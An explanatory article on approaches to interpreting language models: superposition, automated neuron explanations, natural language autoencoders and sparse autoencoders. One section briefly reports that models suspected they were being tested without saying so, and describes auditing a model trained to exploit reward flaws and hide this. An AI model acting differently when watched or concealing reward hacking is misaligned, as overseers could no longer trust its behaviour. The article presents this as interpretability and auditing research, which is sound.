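# Competing approaches to interpreting large language models in 2023, and how far they got

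## What researchers look at inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a score to everything that might come next. Engineers choose its architecture. Training then sets its weights, which number in the hundreds of billions in the largest models, by repeatedly adjusting them to improve the predictions. Nobody writes the rules that the finished network follows, and the weights have no labels. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a trained network's behaviour in terms of its internal parts and computations. Neel Nanda, a researcher in the field, called its definition "annoyingly fuzzy" on the podcast AXRP (2023). He compared the work, as many of his colleagues do, to turning a compiled program back into source code that a person can read.

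The methods researchers used to interpret language models in 2023 differed mainly in which part of the network they treated as meaningful.

### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. They work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose the input is the unfinished sentence "Ada Lovelace wrote the notes, and Ada". If, for simplicity, each word and the comma count as one token, the input has eight tokens.

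A lookup table called the embedding turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers. This vector starts the token's residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) puts its length at hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The stream passes through a stack of blocks (96 in GPT-3), each with an attention layer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer.

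An attention layer consists of several heads, which move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give that token and every earlier one, then adds a transformed, weighted sum of their vectors to the current token's stream. Without attention, the model could use only the final "Ada" to predict the next token, so at best it would predict whatever most often follows "Ada" in its training text. Elhage and colleagues found a pair of heads in two-layer models that improves on this by using the earlier "Ada Lovelace". At "Lovelace", a head in the first layer adds a record to the stream that the previous token was "Ada". At the final "Ada", a head in the second layer, which they named an induction head, gives most of its weight to the position with the matching record and copies "Lovelace" forward as a prediction. Because the second head depends on the output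 of the first, induction heads appear only in models with at least two attention layers.

The MLP layer works on each token separately. It typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has coordinates. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the coordinates and passes it through a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is the neuron's activation for that token. The neuron then multiplies a fixed vector by this activation and adds it to the stream. In a standard design, the MLP layers hold about two-thirds of the weights in the blocks.

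After the last block, a final matrix converts the vector at the last token into logits, the scores for each possible next token, and a standard formula turns these into probabilities. If the induction heads have done their work, "Lovelace" has a high logit. Since every head and neuron only adds to the stream, the final vector is a sum:

final vector = embedding + all head outputs + all MLP outputs

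Apart from some rescaling, each logit therefore splits into contributions from individual components. Much of the interpretability work on language models relies on this convenient property of the architecture.

### Why full access is not an explanation

An activation is a number, or list of numbers, that a network computes internally while processing an input. Anyone who has the weights can run the network on any input, as often as needed, and record every activation exactly, whereas neuroscientists have no comparable access to a brain.

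Full access to a system's internals helps less than one might expect in understanding how it works. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) studied a chip used in the Apple I and the early Atari games console. The researchers had the complete wiring of its 3,510 transistors and a simulator that produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second on its internal state. They ran three video games on it and applied standard data analysis methods from neuroscience. The analysis revealed plenty of structure, but nothing close to what an electrical engineering student learns about such a chip's registers, its adder, and its cycle of fetching and executing instructions.

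In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, an informal note from June 2022, Olah argues that neural networks are hard to interpret because their variables have no names. He compares the weights to a compiled program and the activations to its memory. A line such as y = x + 5 is meaningless to someone who does not know what x and y stand for, and a weight is meaningless to someone who does not know what the activations it connects represent. Testing every input is impractical because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length. Olah concludes that researchers must first break the activations into pieces that a person can understand separately.

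### Directions, features and kinds of evidence

Researchers can look at a single neuron or, more generally, at a direction, which is a fixed combination of neurons or residual-stream coordinates written as a vector. They measure how far an activation points along a direction by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. If two neurons have activations 3 and 1, the direction (0.6, 0.8) gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. A single neuron is the special case (1, 0) or (0, 1). The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special status, because rotating the whole stream, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. But the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which could lead training to align meaningful quantities with individual neurons.

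A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is in French", and most researchers take it to be a direction. Word embeddings are the best-known evidence, since the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to "queen". The term is hard to define, however. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions without committing to any, though they leaned towards defining a feature as any property that a sufficiently large network would represent with a dedicated neuron. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) questioned whether a feature need be a single direction.

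Suppose a direction in a model's activations gives a high reading whenever the text is French. This is correlational evidence. It shows that the activations contain the information, but later layers may not use it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes a suitable one-layer network with random weights and no training from which one can read off, for any two input features, whether both are present. A successful readout may therefore reveal nothing about what the model learned.

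Causal evidence requires an intervention. The simplest is ablation, which means removing a component's contribution, often by setting it to zero, to see what changes. If ablating the French direction stops the model from continuing French text in French, the model was relying on that direction. But an ablation can show that a behaviour depends on a part without showing what the part does. When Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors of their chip one at a time, 1,565 made no difference and 1,560 stopped all three games from starting. Some of the others stopped only one game. Each of these performs a simple function, such as part of an addition, that one game needs and another does not, so it would be misleading to call one the Donkey Kong transistor.

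### Neurons with several meanings

In 2020, researchers had good reason to hope that neurons would be the right units to study. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues had spent thousands of hours on InceptionV1, an image classifier. In *Zoom In* (2020), they reported neurons that detect dog heads, cars, and curves at particular angles. They could also trace in the weights how the network combines its wheel and window detectors to detect a car.

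They also found a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. When they generated images to excite it as strongly as possible, the results contained whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, so the neuron was not detecting some subtle likeness between cats and cars. A neuron that responds to several seemingly unrelated things is called polysemantic. Such neurons make weights hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections, and nobody can consider them one by one.

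The problem is worse in language models. Elhage and colleagues remarked in 2022 that neurons with a single clear meaning seem rare there. A 2020 study by Geva and colleagues, which the essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites, found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model.

Researchers found a clue to the cause in InceptionV1. One of its layers contains a clean car detector, but the next layer spreads the car information over neurons that mainly detect dogs. As long as cars and dogs do not appear together, later layers can still distinguish them, and the network uses one fewer neuron. Olah and colleagues called this superposition. The general superposition hypothesis is that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions.

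For example, three features, A, B and C, can share two neurons whose activations may be negative. The features have directions 120 degrees apart: A is (1, 0), B is (−0.5, 0.87) and C is (−0.5, −0.87). Each active feature, at strength 1, adds its direction to the neurons' activations. Reading a feature back means measuring the activations along its direction and replacing negative results with zero.

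| Active features | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one feature is active, the readings are exact, even though neuron 1 changes for all three features and so has no single meaning. When two are active, each comes back at half strength. When all three are active, the neurons look the same as when none is, so no method could tell the two cases apart. How well the arrangement works therefore depends on sparsity, meaning how rarely the features are active. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, only about 1% of the inputs that contain any feature contain more than one. That share rises to more than half if each feature is active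 on half of inputs.

Elhage and colleagues showed that training finds such arrangements without any prompting. Their toy networks had to compress a list of made-up features x into a smaller number of hidden units h and then rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the matrix W is one feature's direction, and b is a list of learned offsets. The researchers controlled how often each feature was active and how heavily errors on it counted (its importance). With five features of unequal importance, two hidden units, and features that were always active, the network gave the two most important features perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, it stored additional ones in overlapping directions. Five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, formed a regular pentagon, and the best arrangement for three equal, sparse features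 is the triangle in the table. The same network without the ReLU never stored more features than it had hidden units, because it could not filter out the interference. Over a wide range of sparsity, a larger version with 400 features and 30 hidden units stored two features per hidden unit, pointing in exactly opposite directions.

This was the first unambiguous demonstration of superposition in a neural network that its authors knew of. They knew the true features because they had made them up, and they wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Researchers still dispute whether superposition is what makes neurons polysemantic in trained language models, and Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much it contributes compared with other causes. The practical worry was that, if the hypothesis is right, a model's features lie along directions that nobody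 knows in advance and may far outnumber its neurons.

### The field at the start of 2023

By late 2022, at least five organisations were working on mechanistic interpretability: Anthropic, Conjecture, DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood Research. The list comes from Conjecture's *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research* (2022), which summarises conversations among researchers. Many of them saw the field as a way to make advanced AI safe.

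Researchers had explained small models and narrow behaviours in detail. The transformers that Elhage and colleagues analysed in 2021 had at most two layers and no MLP layers, an omission they called "a major weakness". Nanda had worked out that a one-layer transformer adds numbers modulo 113 by converting them into rotations around a circle and combining the angles. The nearest thing to a full account of a behaviour in a real language model described the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to pick out the indirect object of a sentence. Researchers had also found induction heads in models of up to 13 billion parameters, so at least one discovery from tiny models carried over to bigger ones. But GPT-3, with its 175 billion parameters, was more than a thousand times the size of GPT-2 small, and nobody knew what most of its parts did. Redwood Research used the term "streetlight interpretability" for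 the habit of choosing models and behaviours that look easy to interpret.

Researchers disagreed about what they would find beyond the cases that were easiest to interpret. According to Conjecture, some expected clean features and circuits, others expected dense correlations that no human concept would fit, and most placed large transformers somewhere in between. They also disagreed about how central a problem superposition was. Some hoped to train models without it, while others hoped to recover the overlapping directions after training. Some also hoped that language models could soon take over labelling neurons, though Conjecture warned that automatic labels for polysemantic neurons would themselves be polysemantic.

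Interpretability research in 2023 took four main approaches. In automated neuron explanation, one language model describes what activates each individual neuron of another. Sparse autoencoders are small separate networks that learn to rebuild a model's activations from a few active units out of a large set, and researchers then try to explain each learned unit, called a feature. In circuit tracing, researchers use interventions to find which connected components together carry out a particular behaviour, and they study that set, called a circuit, as a whole. In representation reading and steering, researchers choose a concept, such as honesty, find a direction for it by comparing activations on contrasting examples, and use that direction to monitor the model or change its output.

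Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, class the search for chosen concepts as top-down and keep the word "mechanistic" for work that builds up from a network's components. A top-down search will find only what someone thought to look for, so it can miss things nobody has a name for, which work that starts from the components may find.

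## Using one language model to explain another's neurons

GPT-2 XL, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each, or 307,200 neurons in total. A person who spent ten minutes on each would need about 25 years of full-time work, and GPT-2 XL is a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters. In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4, then the company's strongest model, to write an explanation for every one of these neurons. They published the explanations with the paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They also published a score for each explanation, because GPT-4 can write a plausible description of almost anything and there were too many to check by hand.

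### Explain, simulate, score

According to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023), the OpenAI team first ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL and stored the activations. For each neuron, they took the five excerpts with the highest activation on any single token. They gave GPT-4 these excerpts as a list of tokens, each followed by the neuron's activation, and GPT-4 wrote a short explanation such as "days of the week".

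A simulator, also GPT-4, then received the explanation and some new text, but not the neuron's activations. For each token, it predicted how strongly a neuron that fits the explanation would activate. The explanation score is the correlation between its predictions and the real activations.

Suppose the explanation is "days of the week" and the new text is "See you Friday or Sunday":

| | See | you | Friday | or | Sunday |
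|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| Simulated activation | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 2 |

The real activations average 2.8 and the simulated ones 2.4. To get the correlation, subtract each row's average from its entries, multiply the two rows entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the square root of the product of the two sums of squares:

score = 58.4 / √(60.8 × 75.2) ≈ 0.86

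A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the real activations, and 0 means they are no help. Correlation ignores overall scale, so predictions of (0, 0, 4, 0, 3) would still score 1. A simulator that missed Sunday and predicted (0, 0, 10, 0, 0) would still score 0.75.

The choice of new text also affects the score. Most neurons activate rarely, so a random sample may contain hardly any text that activates a given one. According to Atkinson and Feucht's summary of the method, *Automated Interpretability* (2024), the team therefore also calculated "top-and-random" scores, which combine random excerpts with excerpts that activate the neuron strongly. This test is lenient for polysemantic neurons, since an explanation can score well by covering only the meaning that produces the highest activations.

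Correlation measures only whether an explanation predicts when a neuron activates. The team also devised a score based on what the neuron does to the model's output. They replaced the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones while GPT-2 XL was running, and measured how far its next-token probabilities moved from normal. For comparison they replaced the activations with the neuron's average activation, which removes anything the neuron conveys about the particular text:

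ablation score = 1 − (shift with simulated activations) / (shift with average activation)

Here "shift" is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, averaged over tokens and texts. If replacing the neuron's real activations with their average shifts the output by 0.010, and replacing them with the simulated activations shifts it by 0.004, the ablation score is 0.6. Calculating this score for every neuron would have taken too much computation, so Bills and colleagues relied mostly on correlation, which they found to be a reasonable stand-in. They also checked that people preferred the explanations with higher scores. Even a perfect ablation score would show only that the predicted activations can replace the real ones without changing the output, and would not describe the neuron's effect.

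### Most explanations scored poorly

OpenAI reported that the "vast majority" of the explanations scored poorly. Over 1,000 neurons had an explanation that scored at least 0.8, but most of these neurons were "not very interesting". When Lee and colleagues repeated the procedure on randomly chosen neurons, with GPT-4 as the explainer and a cheaper model as the simulator, the average score was 0.12. Scores were lower in later layers. The OpenAI team hoped to interpret the company's largest models, but scores also fell steeply as the model under study got larger.

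A low score can mean that GPT-4 explained a neuron badly, or that the neuron has no short explanation. GPT-4's explanations were clearly part of the problem, since contractors wrote better ones and more capable explainer models scored higher on average. The simulator had not reached human performance either, so some good explanations probably scored lower than they should have.

GPT-4's explanations also tended to be too broad. The team found a neuron that responds to the phrase "don't stop", but an explainer given only the strongest examples could easily describe it as responding to the word "stop". Scores rose in experiments where GPT-4 revised its explanations. GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples to its own explanation, the researchers ran them through GPT-2 XL, and GPT-4 rewrote the explanation using the resulting activations.

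Changing the prompt had less effect. Lee and colleagues replaced the long list of tokens and activations with the plain text followed by the most strongly activating tokens. This cut the prompt from about 2,340 tokens to 960 and improved the explanations of GPT-3.5, an older model, but made no significant difference for GPT-4. Five of the researchers then rated GPT-4's explanations of neurons that had scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's data, without knowing which prompt had produced them. They gave the explanations about 4.4 out of 5, but explanations for such neurons averaged only about 0.23 in the simulation test. Evidently, an explanation can look right beside a neuron's activations and still be a poor basis for predicting them.

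Other experiments suggested that the neurons were also part of the problem. Training models with different activation functions, the nonlinear step inside each neuron, made the neurons easier to explain. The team also searched for directions that GPT-4 could explain better than single neurons. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 explain it and simulate its activations, and then adjusted the direction to correlate better with the simulation. After several rounds, the directions they found in layer 10 had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, against 0.147 for the layer's neurons. GPT-4 could therefore explain some directions far better than it could explain most neurons, but because the search selected for high scores, the result does not show that such directions cover most of what the layer does.

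OpenAI acknowledged several limits of the method. Some neurons may behave in ways too complex for a short explanation, or respond to something people have no word for. The explanations describe a correlation between text and activations but not the mechanism behind it, so even one with a high score could fail on unfamiliar text. They also leave out a neuron's downstream effects. A neuron that activates on full stops might be helping later layers predict a capital letter, or it might be adding one to a count of sentences, and its explanation would be the same in both cases. The procedure also needs a lot of computing power because the simulator has to process text separately for every neuron.

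### Do the explanations pick out the right inputs?

By September 2023, a group based mainly at Stanford had tested the explanations more strictly. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) counted about 1,700 explanations, or 0.6% of the total, that scored at least 0.8, and took a random sample of 300. They read each explanation as a claim that the neuron activates on everything the explanation describes and on nothing else.

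To test whether a neuron activates on the inputs its explanation describes, researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put each into a sentence. To test whether the neuron activates only on those inputs, they searched a large body of text for inputs that activate it and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each one fits the explanation. On average, the neurons activated on 64% of the inputs that fit their explanations (the precision), and 50% of the inputs that activated them fit (the recall). The F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.56, while explanations paired with random neurons scored zero. The neuron for "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The neuron for "color-related words" activated on "violet" and "pink" but not on "magenta".

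Huang and colleagues suggest that explanations with such errors could score above 0.8 because each score was based on ten excerpts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. For example, a neuron might activate only on "2000" but have the explanation "the years 2000 and 2001". The top five excerpts would all contain "2000". If "2001" occurs in one excerpt in a thousand, the chance that any of the five random excerpts contains it is about 0.5%, so the explanation would almost always get a perfect score even though half of it is wrong.

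The study was stricter than OpenAI's in that it counted any activation above zero, however weak, whereas OpenAI's correlation score depends mainly on predicting the strong ones. Its F1 scores correlated slightly negatively (−0.1) with OpenAI's scores, but this shows little because all 300 explanations came from the narrow range above 0.8. The error rates are more serious, since these were supposed to be the best explanations in the set.

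The second part of the study tested causal effects with activation patching, copying an activation from one run of a model into another. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2000 is" with 2001. If a neuron carries the year, then copying its activation from that run into a run on "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer from 2024 to 2001. The researchers built tasks of this kind around numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, concepts that appear in 27% of all explanations. For each task they patched a growing share of the neurons, taking them in random order, in order of the score of an explanation that mentions the concept, or in order of how well their activations tracked the concept.

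Ranking neurons by explanation did about as well as ranking them at random, except on numbers, where it did somewhat better. Ranking them by activations did far better than either. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that tracked the concept best accounted for 80% of the effect. The researchers never found a task in which patching a single neuron changed the answer, so GPT-4 can't be faulted for not identifying one. But the ranking by activations shows that more influential groups of neurons existed, and the explanations were little help in choosing them for editing.

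Part of the problem was ambiguous wording. More than 30% of the explanations contain the phrase "related to". One explanation, "mentions of pizza and related food items", might or might not cover pasta. Another, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", leaves it unclear whether a question mark would count against it. Huang and colleagues suggested that a formal notation, such as a programming language, might be better for writing explanations.

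### Functions whose answer is known

Nobody knows the correct explanation of a real neuron in advance, so Bills and colleagues had made a small test of 19 "neuron puzzles", artificial activation patterns with known meanings. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023), built at MIT, is a much larger test, with over 2,000 functions that the explainer can run but whose code it cannot see. Half of the main set are numerical, such as a straight line with random values in one interval, and the other half transform strings of text. The functions most like neurons return a high number for words associated with one concept, or with either of two. Others look up facts, such as a country's capital, and some of these deliberately return "undefined" for certain inputs, such as every country in Asia. A language model called Vicuna computes the answers for the concept and fact functions.

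The group also introduced a new kind of explainer, an agent that chooses its own inputs. In one run, GPT-4 tested a function on some everyday words, and the function returned 0.98 for "car" and almost zero for "dog" and "house". GPT-4 then tried "bus" (0.98), "boat" (0.0004) and "helicopter" (0.001). It concluded that the function responds to ground transport, but the correct answer was road transport.

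To mark a verbal description, another model had to use it to pick the function's real behaviour out of three options, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. For GPT-4, Schwettmann and colleagues report these success rates:

| Type of function | Agent chooses inputs | Fixed examples only | Fixed examples, then own tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Facts | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

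The agent did badly on concepts when it started from nothing because it tended to try words like "apple" and "dog", which reveal little about a function that responds to arachnids. On string functions, 82% of its verbal descriptions passed, but only 23% passed when it had to write code that reproduced the function exactly, compared with 33% on numerical functions. Overall, the best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. It usually grasped the general behaviour but missed local exceptions.

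The fixed-examples condition is the closest to OpenAI's method, and GPT-4's 89% on concepts is far better than its record on real neurons. The comparison is loose, because an imprecise description can easily pass the three-way test. Still, GPT-4 could usually name a concept when there was one, which suggests that much of the difficulty with GPT-2 XL came from neurons that didn't match a nameable concept.

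### Cheaper scores and specialised explainers

In 2024 researchers tried to make the method cheaper and less likely to give high scores to overly broad explanations. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, observed that simulation scoring favours recall over precision, because random text rarely includes the cases that a broad explanation wrongly covers. One alternative is to have a language model write new text that fits the explanation and count how often the unit activates. This can miss cases too. Given the explanation "stop", the model may write only sentences with "don't stop" and never try "won't stop". Another alternative is to test an explanation on text that activates similar units, which provides harder counterexamples.

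*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), also from EleutherAI, introduced five scoring techniques that take less compute than simulation. One of them, intervention scoring, changes a unit's activation and assesses whether the effect on the output is interpretable. It can therefore explain units that have a clear effect but no obvious pattern in what activates them. The group developed these techniques mainly for the features of sparse autoencoders, where automated scoring became routine. Also in 2024, the startup Transluce trained models specifically to describe neurons. Its system generated several explanations for each neuron and used an automated score to choose between them.

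More recent systems no longer limit each neuron to one explanation. In *NeuronScope* (2026), several language model agents group the text that activates a neuron by meaning, then write and refine an explanation for each group. One neuron, for instance, responded both to statements about causes and to a use of prepositions.

### Putting a whole activation into words

In May 2026 researchers at Anthropic applied the idea behind explanation scores to the whole residual stream. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) explain what the stream contains at one token of one text, whereas Bills and colleagues had explained what one neuron responds to across many texts. As in 2023, an explanation scores well if another model can recover the activations from it, but the researchers also use the score to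 train the models that write and read the explanations. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had proposed a similar design in 2023, and Slava Chalnev developed one independently at about the same time as Anthropic.

A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. One is the verbaliser, a copy of the model under study. The researchers take the activation vector h from a middle or late layer and insert it into the verbaliser's prompt, in the place of one token's embedding. The verbaliser then writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor is another copy, cut off at the layer that h came from. It reads the explanation, without access to h or to the original text, and produces a vector ĥ. Training aims to make the average squared distance between h and ĥ as small as possible:

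L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

fraction of variance explained = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. The reconstructor would explain none of the variance if it always guessed h̄, and all of it if it were perfect. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient training. Reinforcement learning makes the verbaliser more likely to produce explanations that led to a small reconstruction error.

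Nothing in this objective requires the explanation to make sense to a person. In some early runs the text became garbled while the reconstruction kept improving. To prevent this, the researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5, one of Anthropic's own models, read snippets of text and write what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each. They trained both halves of the autoencoder on these summaries, which brought the variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4. The main training then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8, with a penalty on the verbaliser for straying too far from its earlier style. The researchers also checked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points or translating them into French. Each change made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information must be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

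During training, the explanations became more informative on five tests with known answers, though some gains were small. On a classification test, for example, accuracy rose from 83% to 86%. A language model that could read the original text would do well on all five tests, so the tests are useful for comparing versions of the method but do not show that the method is needed.

The researchers also tested the explanations causally. At the end of the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", explanations of Claude Opus 4.6's activations mentioned a plan to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. The researchers edited the explanation to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two resulting vectors to the model's activations. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.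 However, the steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

Anthropic has used the method to audit models before release. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the explanations mentioned Russian long before the answer began. This led the researchers to search for and find training examples that paired prompts translated into English with answers still in the original language. The explanations can also indicate that a model suspects it is being tested, even when it doesn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of the 50 explanations indicated this suspicion. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced the suspicion. They also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing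 evaluations. When the researchers rewrote the test prompts to be more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same. On a test that gives the model a chance to blackmail someone, however, the model voiced the suspicion in more transcripts than the method flagged, probably because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long answer.

In another experiment, a Claude agent investigated a model that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and to hide this. With the autoencoder, the agent could find the root cause of the behavior without seeing any training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. But an agent that could search the pretraining data, which contained documents describing the flaws, usually succeeded without either tool.

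### Known errors of natural language autoencoders

The explanations contain many false statements. One explanation described a passage on Korean royal history as citing the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real historical source that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general statements about a text's theme are true more often than specific ones, and that a statement is more likely to be true if it recurs at several nearby tokens. They recommend reading the explanations for themes and confirming any hypothesis by another method. Training does not seem to reduce the rate of false statements, which stayed roughly flat while the writing got worse.

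An explanation's statements about the text are easier to check than its statements about what the model is doing with the text, which are the ones auditors want. Suppose an explanation mentions dogs when the text is a baking recipe. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an outside examination of the method, does not count this as false, because dogs might have played some part in the computation. An explanation can also credit the model with an inference it never made, because the verbaliser is itself a capable language model and may infer things from the activation that the model under study did not.

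*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that the method identifies activations without explaining the model's behaviour. The training rewards any text that lets the reconstructor tell one activation from another, even if the text doesn't give the reasons for that behaviour. The neuron explanations of 2023 had the same limitation. They described what activations correspond to but left out the computation that produces and uses them.

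The method also takes a lot of computation. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. Each activation's explanation is then about 500 tokens long, so explaining every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) extended the method in November to use activations from several layers and tokens at once, which improved its results. They also reduced the number of false claims. Their tests are closer to an auditor's work than the earlier ones, and include detecting when a misleading hint influenced a model or when the model made something up without saying so. All results improved early in training, but longer training worsened the results on some of the auditing tests.

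## Extracting features with sparse autoencoders

If a network stores its features along overlapping directions, researchers have to find those directions before they can explain the features. In autumn 2023, two groups published nearly the same method for finding them, which was to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a model's activations. Each unit of an SAE has its own direction, and researchers call the units features in the hope that they match the features the model itself represents. In September, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) applied the method to small multilayer models, building on an interim report by Lee Sharkey and colleagues. In October, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) applied it to a single-layer model and studied the results in much more detail. Bricken's team had been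 exploring the idea in parallel, as one of several approaches.

Bricken's group at Anthropic had also tried to avoid the problem by training models without superposition. They pushed the neurons to activate one at a time, but the neurons were still polysemantic. Training on next-token prediction favors such neurons even without superposition, because they can lower the loss. Suppose a text always contains one of four equally common features, each of which determines the next token, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron activates only for the first feature, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise has to guess among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it activates for two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is only ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The group concluded that it would have to look for features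 after training.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two parts. The encoder takes an activation vector x, such as the activations of all the neurons in an MLP layer for one token, and calculates how active each feature is. The decoder then adds up the features' directions, each multiplied by its activation, to produce a reconstruction x̂:

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

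Here E is the encoder's weight matrix, c is a list of offsets, and b is a bias that the SAE subtracts at the start and adds back at the end. The numbers f₁, f₂ and so on are the feature activations, which the ReLU keeps from being negative, and d₁, d₂ and so on are the feature directions. Training adjusts all of these except the activations, which follow from them, to minimise

L = average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

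The first term is the reconstruction error. Minimizing it alone would be useless, because an SAE with as many features as there are neurons could copy each neuron. The second term is the L1 penalty, which grows with the total feature activation and is weighted by λ. All directions have length 1, because otherwise the SAE could avoid the penalty by making the directions very long and the activations very small.

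Suppose a layer has two neurons, b is zero, and the SAE has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Either the first two features or the third alone can rebuild the activation (1.2, 1.6) exactly:

1.2 × (1, 0) + 1.6 × (0, 1) = (1.2, 1.6), at an L1 cost of 2.8

2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), at an L1 cost of 2

The penalty therefore favours the single feature, even if the model stored two separate features that happened to be active together, so a sparse reconstruction is not necessarily the right one. The penalty also makes the activations too small. With λ = 0.2, the lowest total loss comes from activating the third feature at 1.9 instead of 2, because this adds 0.01 to the error but reduces the penalty by 0.02.

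Finding a sparse combination of many directions is a well-studied problem called dictionary learning, and stronger algorithms than SAEs exist for it. Bricken and colleagues chose the SAE partly because it can handle billions of activations. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might extract features that the model itself can't access. An SAE is structured much like an MLP layer, so it should be about as good as the model at separating overlapping features.

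Some features stop activating during training. To reuse these dead features, the researchers paused four times in the first 100,000 of 1 million training steps and looked for features that had not activated in the previous 12,500 steps. For each one, they picked an activation vector at random, strongly favouring vectors that the SAE was reconstructing badly. They rescaled this vector to length 1 and made it the dead feature's new direction. They also set the feature's encoder weights to the same vector, scaled to a fifth of the average length of live features' encoder weights, so that the feature would activate only weakly at first and disturb the others as little as possible. This resampling lowered the total loss and produced more features that looked interpretable.

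### A feature for Arabic script

Bricken and colleagues studied a model with one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 neurons, which they trained on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text. An advantage of such a small model is that each feature's effect on the logits is nearly linear, so it can be calculated from the weights. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion of the model's activation vectors, and concentrated on one with 4,096 features. Of these, 168 never activated in a sample of 100 million tokens, and another 292 activated less than once per million tokens.

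One of the remaining features responds to Arabic script. Arabic characters have their own ranges in Unicode, the standard numbering of characters, so a simple program could check the feature on millions of tokens. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5. The group could not fully explain the weak activations. The learned direction may be at a slight angle to the right one.

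The feature also misses some Arabic text. It is not active on the prefix "al-", the definite article, but a second Arabic feature is active in exactly those places. When a character spans two tokens, the feature activates only on the second, and another feature activates on the first. Over 40 million tokens, the original feature's activation had a correlation of 0.74 with the program's score for Arabic script.

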